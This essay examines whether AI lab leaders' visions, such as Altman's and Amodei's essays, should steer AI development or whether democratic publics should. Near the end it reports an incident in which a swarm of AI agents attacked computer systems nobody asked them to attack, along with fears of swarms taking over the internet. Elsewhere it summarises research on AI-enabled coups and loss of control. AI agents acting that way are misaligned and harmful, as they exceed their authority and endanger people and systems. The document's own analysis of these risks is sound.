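# Should AI Labs' Visions of the Future Steer AI Development, or Should Democratic Publics?

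## What a sociotechnical imaginary is, and what AI company leaders have imagined

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared vision of a desirable future that people hope to reach through science and technology, and that institutions back and act out in public. The term comes from science and technology studies (STS), the study of how science and society shape each other. STS scholars first applied it to governments. More recently, some have applied it to AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, because the heads of two labs have published long-range visions of the world their technology could bring about. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published "The Intelligence Age" in September 2024. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, published "Machines of Loving Grace" that October.

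The two essays bear on a wider dispute about who should steer AI. Critics say a handful of companies are setting a direction for everybody, when that choice belongs to democratic publics. These are the people affected, acting through elections, representatives, assemblies or other procedures that treat them as equals. Amodei answers that people need an inspiring picture of what they stand to gain, as well as warnings. Whether such a picture steers AI development depends on how far it has spread beyond its author, and that spread is part of the definition of a sociotechnical imaginary.

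### From nuclear power to companies

Those scholars, Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard University and Sang-Hyun Kim, began with national policy. A US National Science Foundation award of September 2007 supported a two-year comparison of the United States, South Korea and Germany, described in the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*. In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim (2009) then set out how Americans and South Koreans had imagined nuclear power as part of the nation. In the United States, the state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control and so needed containment. In South Korea, the leading idea was "atoms for development", which the state worked into its scientific, technological and political practice. The two countries responded very differently to shocks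 such as the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and Jasanoff and Kim trace the difference to these imaginaries.

Their 2009 definition, which suits that example, describes "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" reflected in how a particular nation designs and carries out its scientific or technological projects. Richter quotes both this definition and its replacement in *Negotiating the future of AI* (2026), in a chapter written with Christian Katzenbach and Mike Schäfer. Jasanoff wrote the newer definition for *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), which she edited with Kim. It describes imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", based on shared ideas of a social order that would be made possible by advances in science and technology and would also support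 them. *Shaping the future*, a review by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne of 306 papers that use the concept, explains that the revision extended it to corporations, social movements and professional societies.

The 2009 definition of a sociotechnical imaginary covers only national projects. A company's vision falls under the concept because of the 2015 revision. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), a close comparison of the Altman and Amodei essays, mistakenly credits the 2015 wording to the 2009 paper.

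Each part of that revised definition sets a condition:

- **Shared.** One person or a small circle can start an imaginary, but in Jasanoff's account the vision rises to that status only when it is "communally adopted", a phrase that Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, quotes in order to question it.
- **Institutionally backed.** Powerful organisations commit themselves to the vision. The 2009 paper, as Richter quotes it, looks for this in development priorities, funding and physical infrastructure.
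- **Publicly performed.** People enact the vision where others can see it. Scholars therefore study hearings, speeches, court rulings and protests as well as published plans.
- **Desirable.** Jasanoff puts hope first because she thinks efforts to create new technology draw on "positive visions of social progress", words that Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff* quotes from the 2015 book. Fears may come along with the hope.

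A forecast meets few of these conditions. A forecaster says what will probably happen, while people who hold an imaginary also think that future ought to happen and put resources into it. Jasanoff herself warned, in a passage that Carrigan cites, that the concept would become superficial if scholars applied it to every prediction. An advertisement is not an imaginary either, though the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Methodological Pointers* lists advertising campaigns as evidence of what corporations imagine. What people say about AI can also differ from what they commit to. Richter reports a proposal by Jascha Bareis and Katzenbach to separate AI narratives, which are very similar across the United States, China, France and Germany, from AI imaginaries, which differ sharply between those countries.

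The concept closest to a sociotechnical imaginary is the vanguard vision, the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner's term for a future that a small group close to a technology promotes before the wider society has taken it up. In Barkett's summary, the vanguard claims the authority to say which futures are possible and which are desirable. A vanguard vision can have the same content as an imaginary, but it isn't yet widely shared.

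### What Altman and Amodei describe

Altman's essay, published on his website on 23 September 2024, runs to about a thousand words. In its best-known line, he wrote that he thought superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans, was possible "in a few thousand days (!)", as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*. Three thousand days is a little over eight years. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age" will bring "next leap in prosperity"*, Altman allowed that it might take longer and suggested that AI systems might eventually make scientific discoveries on their own. The blog post *Sam Altman’s The Intelligence Age* (2024) reproduces his nearer-term promises, in which each person eventually has "a personal AI team" of virtual experts, and children have tutors who teach any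 subject in any language at the child's own pace.

Altman said this future depends on a great deal of energy, many chips and cheaper computing power. If computing power stays scarce, he warned, wars could break out over it and AI could become a tool for the rich, as heise online reported in *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*. His warning is also an argument for building more of what OpenAI needs. Altman wrote another essay of this kind, "The Gentle Singularity", in 2025.

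Amodei wrote ten times as much and tried to explain his reasoning. He dislikes the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work) and prefers "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do anything a person working at a computer can do, and it carries out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. Millions of copies run at once, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later, and his essay describes what could happen in the five to ten years after that "if everything goes right".

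Amodei borrows his method from economics. He argues that extra intelligence helps only until something else becomes the bottleneck, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five possible bottlenecks: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Applying this to biology, he estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks many of these discoveries were possible before anyone was clever enough to notice them. Biologists knew of the bacterial mechanism behind CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but about 25 years passed before anyone saw that they could edit genes with it. If more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold, biologists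 would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

Much of the rest of Amodei's vision depends on this tenfold rate, which he says is a guess and which is not based on a model or data set. Barkett lists the results Amodei projects: cures for most infectious disease and most mental illness, the elimination of most cancer, the prevention of Alzheimer's, and a doubled human lifespan. In his projection, growth could also bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head within a decade. In politics, Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting victory of liberal democracy over authoritarian rule. This hope is a different kind of claim, because faster research does not determine who governs.

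### Why write such a thing, and how readers took it

Amodei opens by explaining why he and Anthropic had mostly avoided discussing AI's benefits. He thought market forces would deliver many of them anyway, whereas work on the risks could change the outcome. He also thought companies that praise AI can "come off like propagandists". He disliked the grandiosity of AI leaders who talk as if they had a mission to save humanity, and thought it dangerous "to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world". In his view, talk of uploaded minds and space travel also puts most people off and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

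He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks that most people underestimate how good the outcome could be, and that people need "something we're fighting for", as well as fear, to move them to cooperate. He also thinks a concrete vision advances discussion more than a heavily hedged one. He expected to have got plenty wrong, so he proposed that specialists in biology, economics, international relations and other fields write a better version, but he did not propose asking the people who would live in that future.

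Losey, in *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, welcomed optimism from a scientist known for gloom, when almost everyone else, in Losey's view, was panicking. Altman's essay had a more mixed reception. McKay, in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, admired its conviction, but noted that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had called it a victory lap and wondered whether it was premature. The news site TechCrunch called the essay speculative. All of these reactions come from people who write about technology, so we can infer little from them about what other people thought of the essays, or whether they read them.

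### Barkett's comparison

In a February 2026 paper, Barkett, at Columbia University, compared the two essays using critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that relates a text's wording and omissions to its writer's position. Barkett found that Altman comes across as a prophet and Amodei as a scientist, but that both essays use the same four rhetorical moves.

"Self-exemption" means rejecting the role of prophet while still making prophecies. Amodei objects to leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts the end of most disease. "Teleological naturalization" means presenting AI as the next stage of history, so that decisions by particular firms and investors seem inevitable. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and says the path to the next one is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". "Qualified acknowledgment"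 means admitting a problem but fitting it into an optimistic story, as when Altman discusses lost jobs and writes, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do". The last move is "implicit indispensability", in which firms never boast of their importance because they "need only describe a future that cannot be reached without them".

The support for these four is uneven. It is strongest for inevitability, since Amodei says outright that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail it. Self-exemption fits Amodei well but not Altman. Barkett's only example from Altman is the remark that the new age "will not be an entirely positive story", which admits a risk but does not disavow prophecy. Barkett also calls this Altman's single concession to risk, overlooking his warning about war and the rich. To support indispensability, Barkett counts two mentions of Anthropic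 in Amodei's essay and says that neither author discusses the commercial dynamics of AI. But Amodei names the company twice in his introduction and again in the later passage Barkett quotes, and the introduction also says that "powerful market forces" drive the technology. Barkett's point still holds in a weaker form, since Amodei does not discuss Anthropic's revenue or investors.

Barkett considers two less suspicious readings, one of which is that Amodei's preface is the ordinary hedging a careful writer does before making bold claims. Barkett's test is whether a caveat narrows the claims that follow it or introduces real alternatives, and the preface does neither. That seems right, but the five bottlenecks do narrow Amodei's claims, because they are his grounds for rejecting an overnight transformation. They don't narrow them much, though, since he also says he is open to 1,000 years of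 progress in the same five to ten years.

On the other reading, the essays are signals to investors and regulators. Talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation, and talk of curing disease makes regulators friendlier. Barkett partly accepts this, but argues that the essays also help to create the role of authorised steward of humanity's future, which the executives then appear simply to occupy. If so, stricter disclosure rules would not solve the problem. But two essays are not enough to establish Barkett's argument. Barkett reasons that if rivals sound alike despite having every incentive to sound different, they must be under some common pressure from their position. Yet firms that raise money from similar investors might sound alike for that reason, and Amodei, who published weeks after Altman, could have imitated him. Barkett concedes in the methods section that imitation may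 explain part of the likeness, but writes in the conclusion that the two institutions arrived at it "independently". A comparison with an AI developer in a different position would help, but Barkett says no firm offers a direct one. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society advises combining several methods and kinds of source, which here might mean using investor documents or interviews with staff.

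### Is a chief executive's essay an imaginary?

An AI company leader's personal vision is not yet a sociotechnical imaginary under the guidance of the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society. The program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* attributes imaginaries to technology companies such as IBM and Apple, but not to individuals. One person's vision becomes an imaginary only if it takes hold "in other minds" and people start working to make it real. Leaders of institutions are especially well placed to bring that about.

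The book that widened the definition includes William Kelleher Storey's chapter on Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and colonial politician in southern Africa. In Storey's account, Rhodes's "personal sociotechnical vision" of mining, agriculture and racially divided building grew into a collective imaginary. BSLS's review *Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, eds., Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2017) recounts how it supplied the infrastructure of a racist state in the twentieth century. Historians can say that Rhodes's vision became collective because they can point to what other people later built.

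Nobody can yet do the same for the 2024 essays. They are public and describe futures their authors want. Each author runs an organisation whose staff are building the technology, so a shared imaginary inside OpenAI or Anthropic is quite plausible, although a chief executive's essay is weak evidence of what employees believe. Whether people outside the companies share the vision is an open question. Barkett calls the essays an "imaginary-in-formation" and leaves their reception to later research. Even that research might not settle the question, because Jasanoff's threshold is vague. Carrigan suspects that scholars call a vision communal merely because it has spread, and points out that a vision can be widely performed but weakly shared, or the reverse.

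"Vanguard vision" is therefore the safer term for what Altman and Amodei have published. It also makes it harder to prove the more serious charge against them, that their visions push rival futures aside. A vision that few people outside the industry have adopted would need some other means of doing that, such as money.

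## Do the companies' visions crowd out other futures?

A vision might push other futures aside even if few people have adopted it, but critics who make this charge mean different things. Some mean that journalists, officials and voters hear so much about the labs' preferred future that they seldom consider another. Some mean that money, skilled people and computing power go into one line of development, leaving little for others. Others mean lock-in, where one set of values or institutions becomes very hard to reverse.

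These claims need different evidence. To show a loss of attention, researchers would have to count whose visions appear in news coverage and policy debate, and check whether other visions appear less often as the labs' visions spread. To show a loss of resources, they would have to find another project that went without resources because investors or governments believed the labs. Showing that the labs are rich would not be enough. Lock-in is the hardest to show, because researchers would have to identify a mechanism that would keep a choice in place even after most people regretted it.

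Barkett calls the process foreclosure. Once a vision seems natural, a slower or differently governed path for AI never comes up, so nobody needs to argue against it. Barkett left open whether readers respond this way. The wider argument depends on three premises: that visions influence what people build, that the labs' visions outweigh others because of the labs' resources, and that those visions leave out futures people might prefer.

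### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies (STS), supports the idea that visions influence what people build. Its researchers study how people use predictions in the present to raise money, coordinate work and manage uncertainty (Brown and Michael, 2003, *A Sociology of Expectations*), rather than trying to predict the future themselves.

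The process starts when someone describes what a technology could do. If investors, regulators and future users take the description seriously, they make plans that depend on it. Those plans create what Harro van Lente and colleagues call "mutually binding obligations and agendas" (quoted in Nerlich, 2017, *Promises, promises, promises*). Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that promises turn into requirements, so engineers who said something could be done later have to do it. One of his examples is the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

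This can happen even when nobody intends a promise. Nerlich discusses a passage in which the scientist David Keith described solar geoengineering, a way of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, as cheap and technically easy. Keith went on to warn of the dangers, but someone who read only that passage might conclude that the idea deserved investment. Other people could likewise drop Amodei's caveats when they repeat his predictions.

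Expectations attract effort more reliably than they come true. Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, and observed that "the past is littered with failed futures". Even if the labs' visions fail, they can still crowd out other futures by using up money that other projects needed.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI is an extreme case of hype. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, whereas a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined date is almost impossible to check, so the excitement and investment can continue. That describes some talk about AGI, but Amodei's essay gave a possible date and a list of medical results that people can check. The argument also relies on statements by AI leaders and investors, and Belsunces Gonçalves does not try to measure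 where the money would otherwise have gone.

### "Power and Progress"

MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson offer historical evidence in their book "Power and Progress" (2023). They accept that technology has made people far better off in the long run, but argue that who gains, and how soon, depends on choices made by powerful people. Persuasion is one of the forms of power they describe. In a passage quoted in City Journal, they call the current direction of technology "an influential shared vision" and deny that it is inevitable progress.

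Their clearest case of a vision shaping what people built is the Panama Canal. Ferdinand de Lesseps had succeeded at Suez with a sea-level canal without locks, and he insisted on the same design for Panama, where the ground and the diseases were quite different. Investors trusted him, but around 20,000 workers died, and his company collapsed in 1889.

The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, calls this an odd example because the canal has made Panama much richer than its neighbours. But that was the American canal, which opened in 1914 and used the locks Lesseps had rejected, so Smith's objection doesn't answer the point about Lesseps. The case is also weak evidence for worries about lock-in, because a rival design replaced the dominant vision within 25 years.

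Acemoglu and Johnson's best-known proposal is to steer inventors towards machines that help workers, which they think societies can do. Some machines replace workers, while others make workers more productive or give them new tasks, which gives employers a reason to hire and to pay more. Acemoglu and Johnson blame labour-replacing textile machinery for the stagnant incomes of working people in early industrial Britain.

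Smith replies that China and Bangladesh industrialised with descendants of the same machines while their wages rose fast. Incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990. He also thinks Acemoglu and Johnson sort technologies arbitrarily, because they credit the telegraph with creating jobs but blame modern communications for sending jobs abroad. He cites Larry Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, who pointed out that Acemoglu's own research with Pascual Restrepo found that industrial robots did harm, but that investment in information technology generally had either no effect or a positive one.

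The textile reply seems to undermine the book's thesis only partly. Identical machines had opposite results, which suggests that institutions and bargaining power matter a great deal, as Acemoglu and Johnson also believe. But the same evidence makes it doubtful that anyone could tell in advance which inventions to favour.

Smith's other complaint is more relevant to the labs. He doesn't see why winning an argument in an open democracy belongs in the same category as slavery or feudalism. If people adopt a vision because someone convinced them, it is hard to say that it has crowded out the alternatives. His complaint is weaker when one side can afford to build its future without convincing the public.

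### Who can afford to build

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities produced one. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95, which makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce the models or audit how they were made.

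The count comes from a list that the research group Epoch AI selects by hand, using criteria such as state-of-the-art results and high citation rates. A small system built for one hospital or one language community would be unlikely to qualify. Still, the gap between 87 and one is too wide to be due to the selection method alone.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that opposes concentrated corporate power over AI, attributes the gap to who owns the infrastructure. "There is no AI without Big Tech", Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West wrote in its 2023 report, as quoted in *AI Industry Expectations and Underperforming Imaginaries* (Stanusch, Rogers and colleagues, 2024). Training a leading model takes computing power that only a few firms can supply. In its 2025 report, "Artificial Power", AI Now added that companies use the prospect of AGI to dismiss objections about what AI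 costs and whom it harms today.

AI Now's explanation supports the claim about resources but gives visions a smaller role. The same firms would still own the data centres if Altman and Amodei had published nothing. The industry's share of notable models had also been growing for a decade, so essays from 2024 can't have caused most of the rise. Older expectations about AI may have contributed by drawing in investors, but so far nobody has separated their effect from that of the cost of computing. Concentrated resources also don't mean a single vision, since Chinese organisations released 30 of the notable models of 2025 and American ones released 50.

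### The TESCREAL thesis

The most sweeping account of what the labs' visions leave out comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), they ask why so many organisations treat AGI as an obvious goal. Their answer is a family of seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings through technology
- extropianism, an especially optimistic form of transhumanism from the 1980s and 1990s
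- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will soon outrun ours and transform the world
- cosmism, in its modern form a hope of merging with machines and spreading through space
- rationalism, here meaning an online community devoted to better reasoning and to the dangers of AI
- effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

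Gebru and Torres trace this family to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century, whose members wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also claim that AGI's supporters today share the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence. In their view, the pursuit of AGI displaces systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test for safety in the ordinary way.

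Torres was already using the acronym in articles in 2023, when James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that it lumps together people with opposed politics and ignores a long tradition of left-wing futurism. The same objection applies to Belsunces Gonçalves, who describes the champions of AGI as libertarians and longtermists who reject democratic regulation. Many longtermists want governments to regulate AI much more strictly, and in 2025 Amodei called for a federal transparency standard for the companies developing the most advanced models.

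The ancestry is also weak evidence about what people now want. Someone can hope that AI will cure Alzheimer's disease without sharing any of Huxley's views. The claim that such views persist at the labs would matter more, but quotations from prominent figures can't show what people across whole organisations believe. A system meant to do everything is harder to test than one meant to read X-rays, so Gebru and Torres's point about safety testing stands regardless of the history.

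### Rival visions

Researchers can still find visions of AI's future other than the labs'. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto-like text from each of three camps. For people who fear human extinction, it uses "The Problem" by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international "off switch" for the development of superintelligence. For accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, it uses "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. For critics of AI's present harms, it uses the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. DAIR wants affected communities to take part in research from the start and defends their right to refuse a technology altogether.

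Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future each text describes, whose interests and values it favours, what role it gives science, and how much control it leaves to people. The answers differ sharply. MIRI and Andreessen both come from circles whose ideologies Gebru and Torres describe as one bundle, yet MIRI would halt the AI development that Andreessen wants to free from restrictions.

Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in all the texts, meaning that each presents the future as settled unless people adopt its remedy. They think this narrows the choices that governments consider. But people usually warn that something will happen "unless we act" because they think the outcome is open. The label fits Andreessen, who has faith in markets, better than it fits DAIR, whose staff insist that communities can say no.

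Oldenburg and Papyshev's evidence on policy points to competition between visions. They credit critics of present harms with informing the European Union's AI Act. They find both catastrophic risks and everyday harms on the agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute, and an accelerationist turn in American policy under President Trump. They also cite Onur Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the draft AI Act, which found conflicting ideas of what AI is and how far law should guide it. They concede that they don't know how any of these ideas reached policymakers. None of the three texts they compare comes from an AI lab, so the comparison can't show how much influence the labs' own visions have.

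*How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy* (Stanusch and Rogers, 2026) examined the industry more directly. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and he was back in charge within five days. Stanusch and Rogers collected about 1,900 posts from LinkedIn and 1,700 from X, mapped which posts clustered together, and read the most prominent ones closely.

Three visions dominated the industry's side. Stanusch and Rogers use "longtermism" to mean posts about AGI and human extinction. "Techno-hagiography" portrays Altman as a lone genius and returning hero. "Regulatory ambivalence" is the view that AI needs rules but that governments are too ignorant to write them, so the industry should take the lead. Stanusch and Rogers argue that these visions help companies deal with criticism in two ways. Talk of a dramatic future draws attention away from present harms, and when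 companies do admit a problem, they present themselves as best able to solve it.

Stanusch and Rogers also found opposition on X, where some users demanded urgent government regulation and others attacked racism and the dominance of white men in the industry. They conclude that the industry's monopoly on the future "is not (yet) complete".

The study's sampling may account for part of the contrast between LinkedIn and X. The researchers found LinkedIn posts by searching for Altman's name, which is likely to turn up admirers on a site for self-promotion. For X, they began with organisations that appeared in web searches for phrases such as "AI justice", "AI ethics" and "AI harms", then followed people who worked there, so the sample was bound to include critics. They found no trace of some other concerns, including AI's effects on the climate and on working conditions. That might be a sign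 of crowding out, but people arguing about a chief executive's dismissal had little reason to bring up either subject.

Earlier work supports a milder claim, that industry gets the most attention but other views are still heard. In the 2024 collection by Stanusch and colleagues, Christian Katzenbach and Vanessa Richter report that industry dominated both a survey of experts and a decade of Twitter discussion in Germany and the United States, up to 2021. In interviews, they also found a rival view among academics, campaigners and some journalists, who saw AI as an ordinary tool under human control. None of these studies follows a rival vision over time to see whether the labs' visions made it fade.

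### Lock-in and the long reflection

Longtermists, whom Gebru and Torres count among the culprits, have written some of the most detailed warnings about lock-in. In "What We Owe the Future" (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill defines value lock-in as an event that causes one set of values to persist for an extremely long time. Past rulers could not lock in their values because they died, their successors changed course and their subjects rebelled. Advanced AI could remove those limits. AI systems would not age, and a regime could copy them exactly and use them to enforce its founding goals indefinitely.

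Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford where MacAskill works, has developed the political side of this worry. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems did that work, a head of state or the leaders of an AI company could seize power with the help of very few people. A claim of lock-in requires this kind of mechanism, but it is still a forecast, and it depends much more on who controls the systems than on whose essay the public has read.

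The warning also applies to democratic majorities. For most of history, large numbers of people accepted slavery, and a society that had permanently fixed its values then would have made a terrible mistake. MacAskill thinks people today probably have moral blind spots too. By this reasoning, a worldwide referendum could be as dangerous as a company's plan if nobody could undo its result. Even Amodei's "eternal 1991" is a hope that liberal democracy will last for ever, although that system at least lets people change their minds.

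In "The Precipice" (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, proposed a way to avoid locking in a future too early. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level. It would then enter a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, to work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems.

But somebody would have to run it. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that stopping everyone from taking irreversible steps for so long would require something close to a world government, which might never give up its power. Somebody would also have to decide whose views count, what happens to those who refuse to wait, and when the reflection is over. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to make some institutions permanent to keep everything else open. He prefers a world where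 many societies can experiment and people can move between them, but that world would also need rules that no single society could overturn, and somebody with the authority to write them.

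## What could give a private company the right to steer AI?

In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of CBS's "60 Minutes" asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. Amodei also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people at a few companies making decisions about AI. Bolt (2026) discussed the exchange in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* and argued that it was fine that nobody had elected Amodei.

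The heads of drug companies are unelected too, but their companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new drug. AI developers faced no such requirement when Amodei gave his answer. Congress had passed no law requiring safety tests, so developers largely policed themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

A company's release of an AI model can be legal and do a great deal of good even if the company lacks legitimacy, meaning the right to make that choice for everyone it affects. In "Justification and Legitimacy" (1999), the philosopher A. John Simmons drew this distinction for states. He argued that a state's good works may show that it is worth having, but that its right to rule a particular person has to come from its dealings with that person, such as the person's consent. Seth Lazar makes a similar distinction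 about the power people exercise through computer systems in "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation" (2024). He asks what people use this power for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to hold it, so a company that used AI to cure cancer would have answered only the first question.

Other philosophers tie authority more closely to results. In "The Morality of Freedom" (1986), Joseph Raz argued that experts can have authority over people who would do better following them than relying on their own judgement. He made an exception for cases where deciding for yourself matters more than deciding correctly. On Raz's view, AI researchers may well have authority over how to test a model for dangerous behaviour. They would have much less authority over how many job losses to accept in exchange for faster medical research, because that depends on what people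 value.

### Careful builders and slow laws

Amodei's main defence is that careful companies make AI safer than it would be without them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt the safety methods that a careful lab publishes and copy its practices so as not to lose recruits to it. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

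The only evidence he gives for this is his own account, and he admits that a leading lab also speeds up the whole field. Anyone could make the same defence. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Amodei and six colleagues then left OpenAI to build AI more safely. Each group added another competitor while believing it would be more careful than the last.

Amodei also argues, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), that law is too slow. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in "The Lord of the Rings" who takes a day to say hello. In the years Congress can take to act, he writes, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses. He also thought early laws would probably target the wrong risks, so Anthropic at first supported only transparency rules. By June he thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation, modelled on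 the US agency that certifies aircraft. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could block models that failed.

Slow lawmaking can justify a temporary role for a company in steering AI. Someone who arrives first at a road accident may direct traffic until the police come, but doesn't gain a right to control the road afterward. AI labs have a weaker claim than that person, because their own speed is part of the reason the law can't keep up.

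A company that stands in for the proper authority should at least help establish it, and Amodei has repeatedly asked for regulation. Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safety rules and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors, Rogelberg reports. That money may bring a law sooner, but it also gives Anthropic far more influence over the law's contents than an ordinary voter has. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused people who publicise AI dangers of wanting "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He feared that such rules would wipe out open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The June proposal applies only above a threshold of computing power, so it would spare small developers, but it could still cover the largest open models.

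### Democracies and authoritarian states

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first and democracies with advanced AI second. AI companies come last because they lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". He wants to arm democracies with AI, within limits, because he sees no other way to stop dictatorships that could use it to watch everyone and crush all dissent. In his June essay, he also proposes a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries.

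If Amodei is right about the danger, it must be defeated for any public to have a say. But democracies can lead in AI without their publics steering it. An American company could beat every Chinese rival while building something most Americans didn't want. The argument supports export controls, which governments set by law. It doesn't explain why Anthropic or OpenAI, rather than a public laboratory or a company under strict public rules, should choose what to build. Amodei points out that Chinese people have no voice in their government's decisions, but they would have none in the coalition's either.

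Competition with China also leaves voters less time to make decisions. Amodei now accepts part of this point, since one of his reasons for slowing down is that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and needs time to deliberate.

### Access and adoption

OpenAI's "Our principles" (April 2026) offers a different defence, that giving many people access to AI spreads power instead of concentrating it. Broad access can have this effect, and a good example is the right proposed in Amodei's June essay for anyone facing government action to use AI at least as capable as the government's.

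People with access to a company's AI still don't decide what the company trains, what its models refuse to do, or when it withdraws them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model that many people were attached to, from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The users had some influence, but OpenAI made both decisions.

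Marc Andreessen and other accelerationists would leave the decision to builders and markets. In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen argues that a sale happens only when buyer and seller both expect to gain, and that inventors keep about 2% of the value they create while the rest goes to society. On this view, if hundreds of millions of people choose to use AI, they have consented to it.

Many of the people affected never made that choice. CBS News reported that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses in late 2025, and Amodei told the network that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. An employer chooses to buy Claude, but the trainee whom the employer no longer hires has no say in that decision. Nor does a hospital patient choose to have someone use AI to steal their records. Even a user's consent can mean little once schools and employers expect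 everyone to use the technology. David Hume made this point in 1748 about citizens who supposedly consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who could leave only by jumping into the sea.

Every important technology affects people who didn't buy it. Andreessen could reply that giving each of them a veto would have stopped electricity and cars, and he would be right, but societies didn't leave those effects to the market. They passed laws on pollution, safety and liability, which gave these people a say without a veto. Andreessen's own venture capital firm also spends money on elections. In 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

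### Who should set the pace?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Another was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

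His plan has three parts. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government support where the law requires it. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but should not set the pace. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he argues, evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic staff will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen,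 the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

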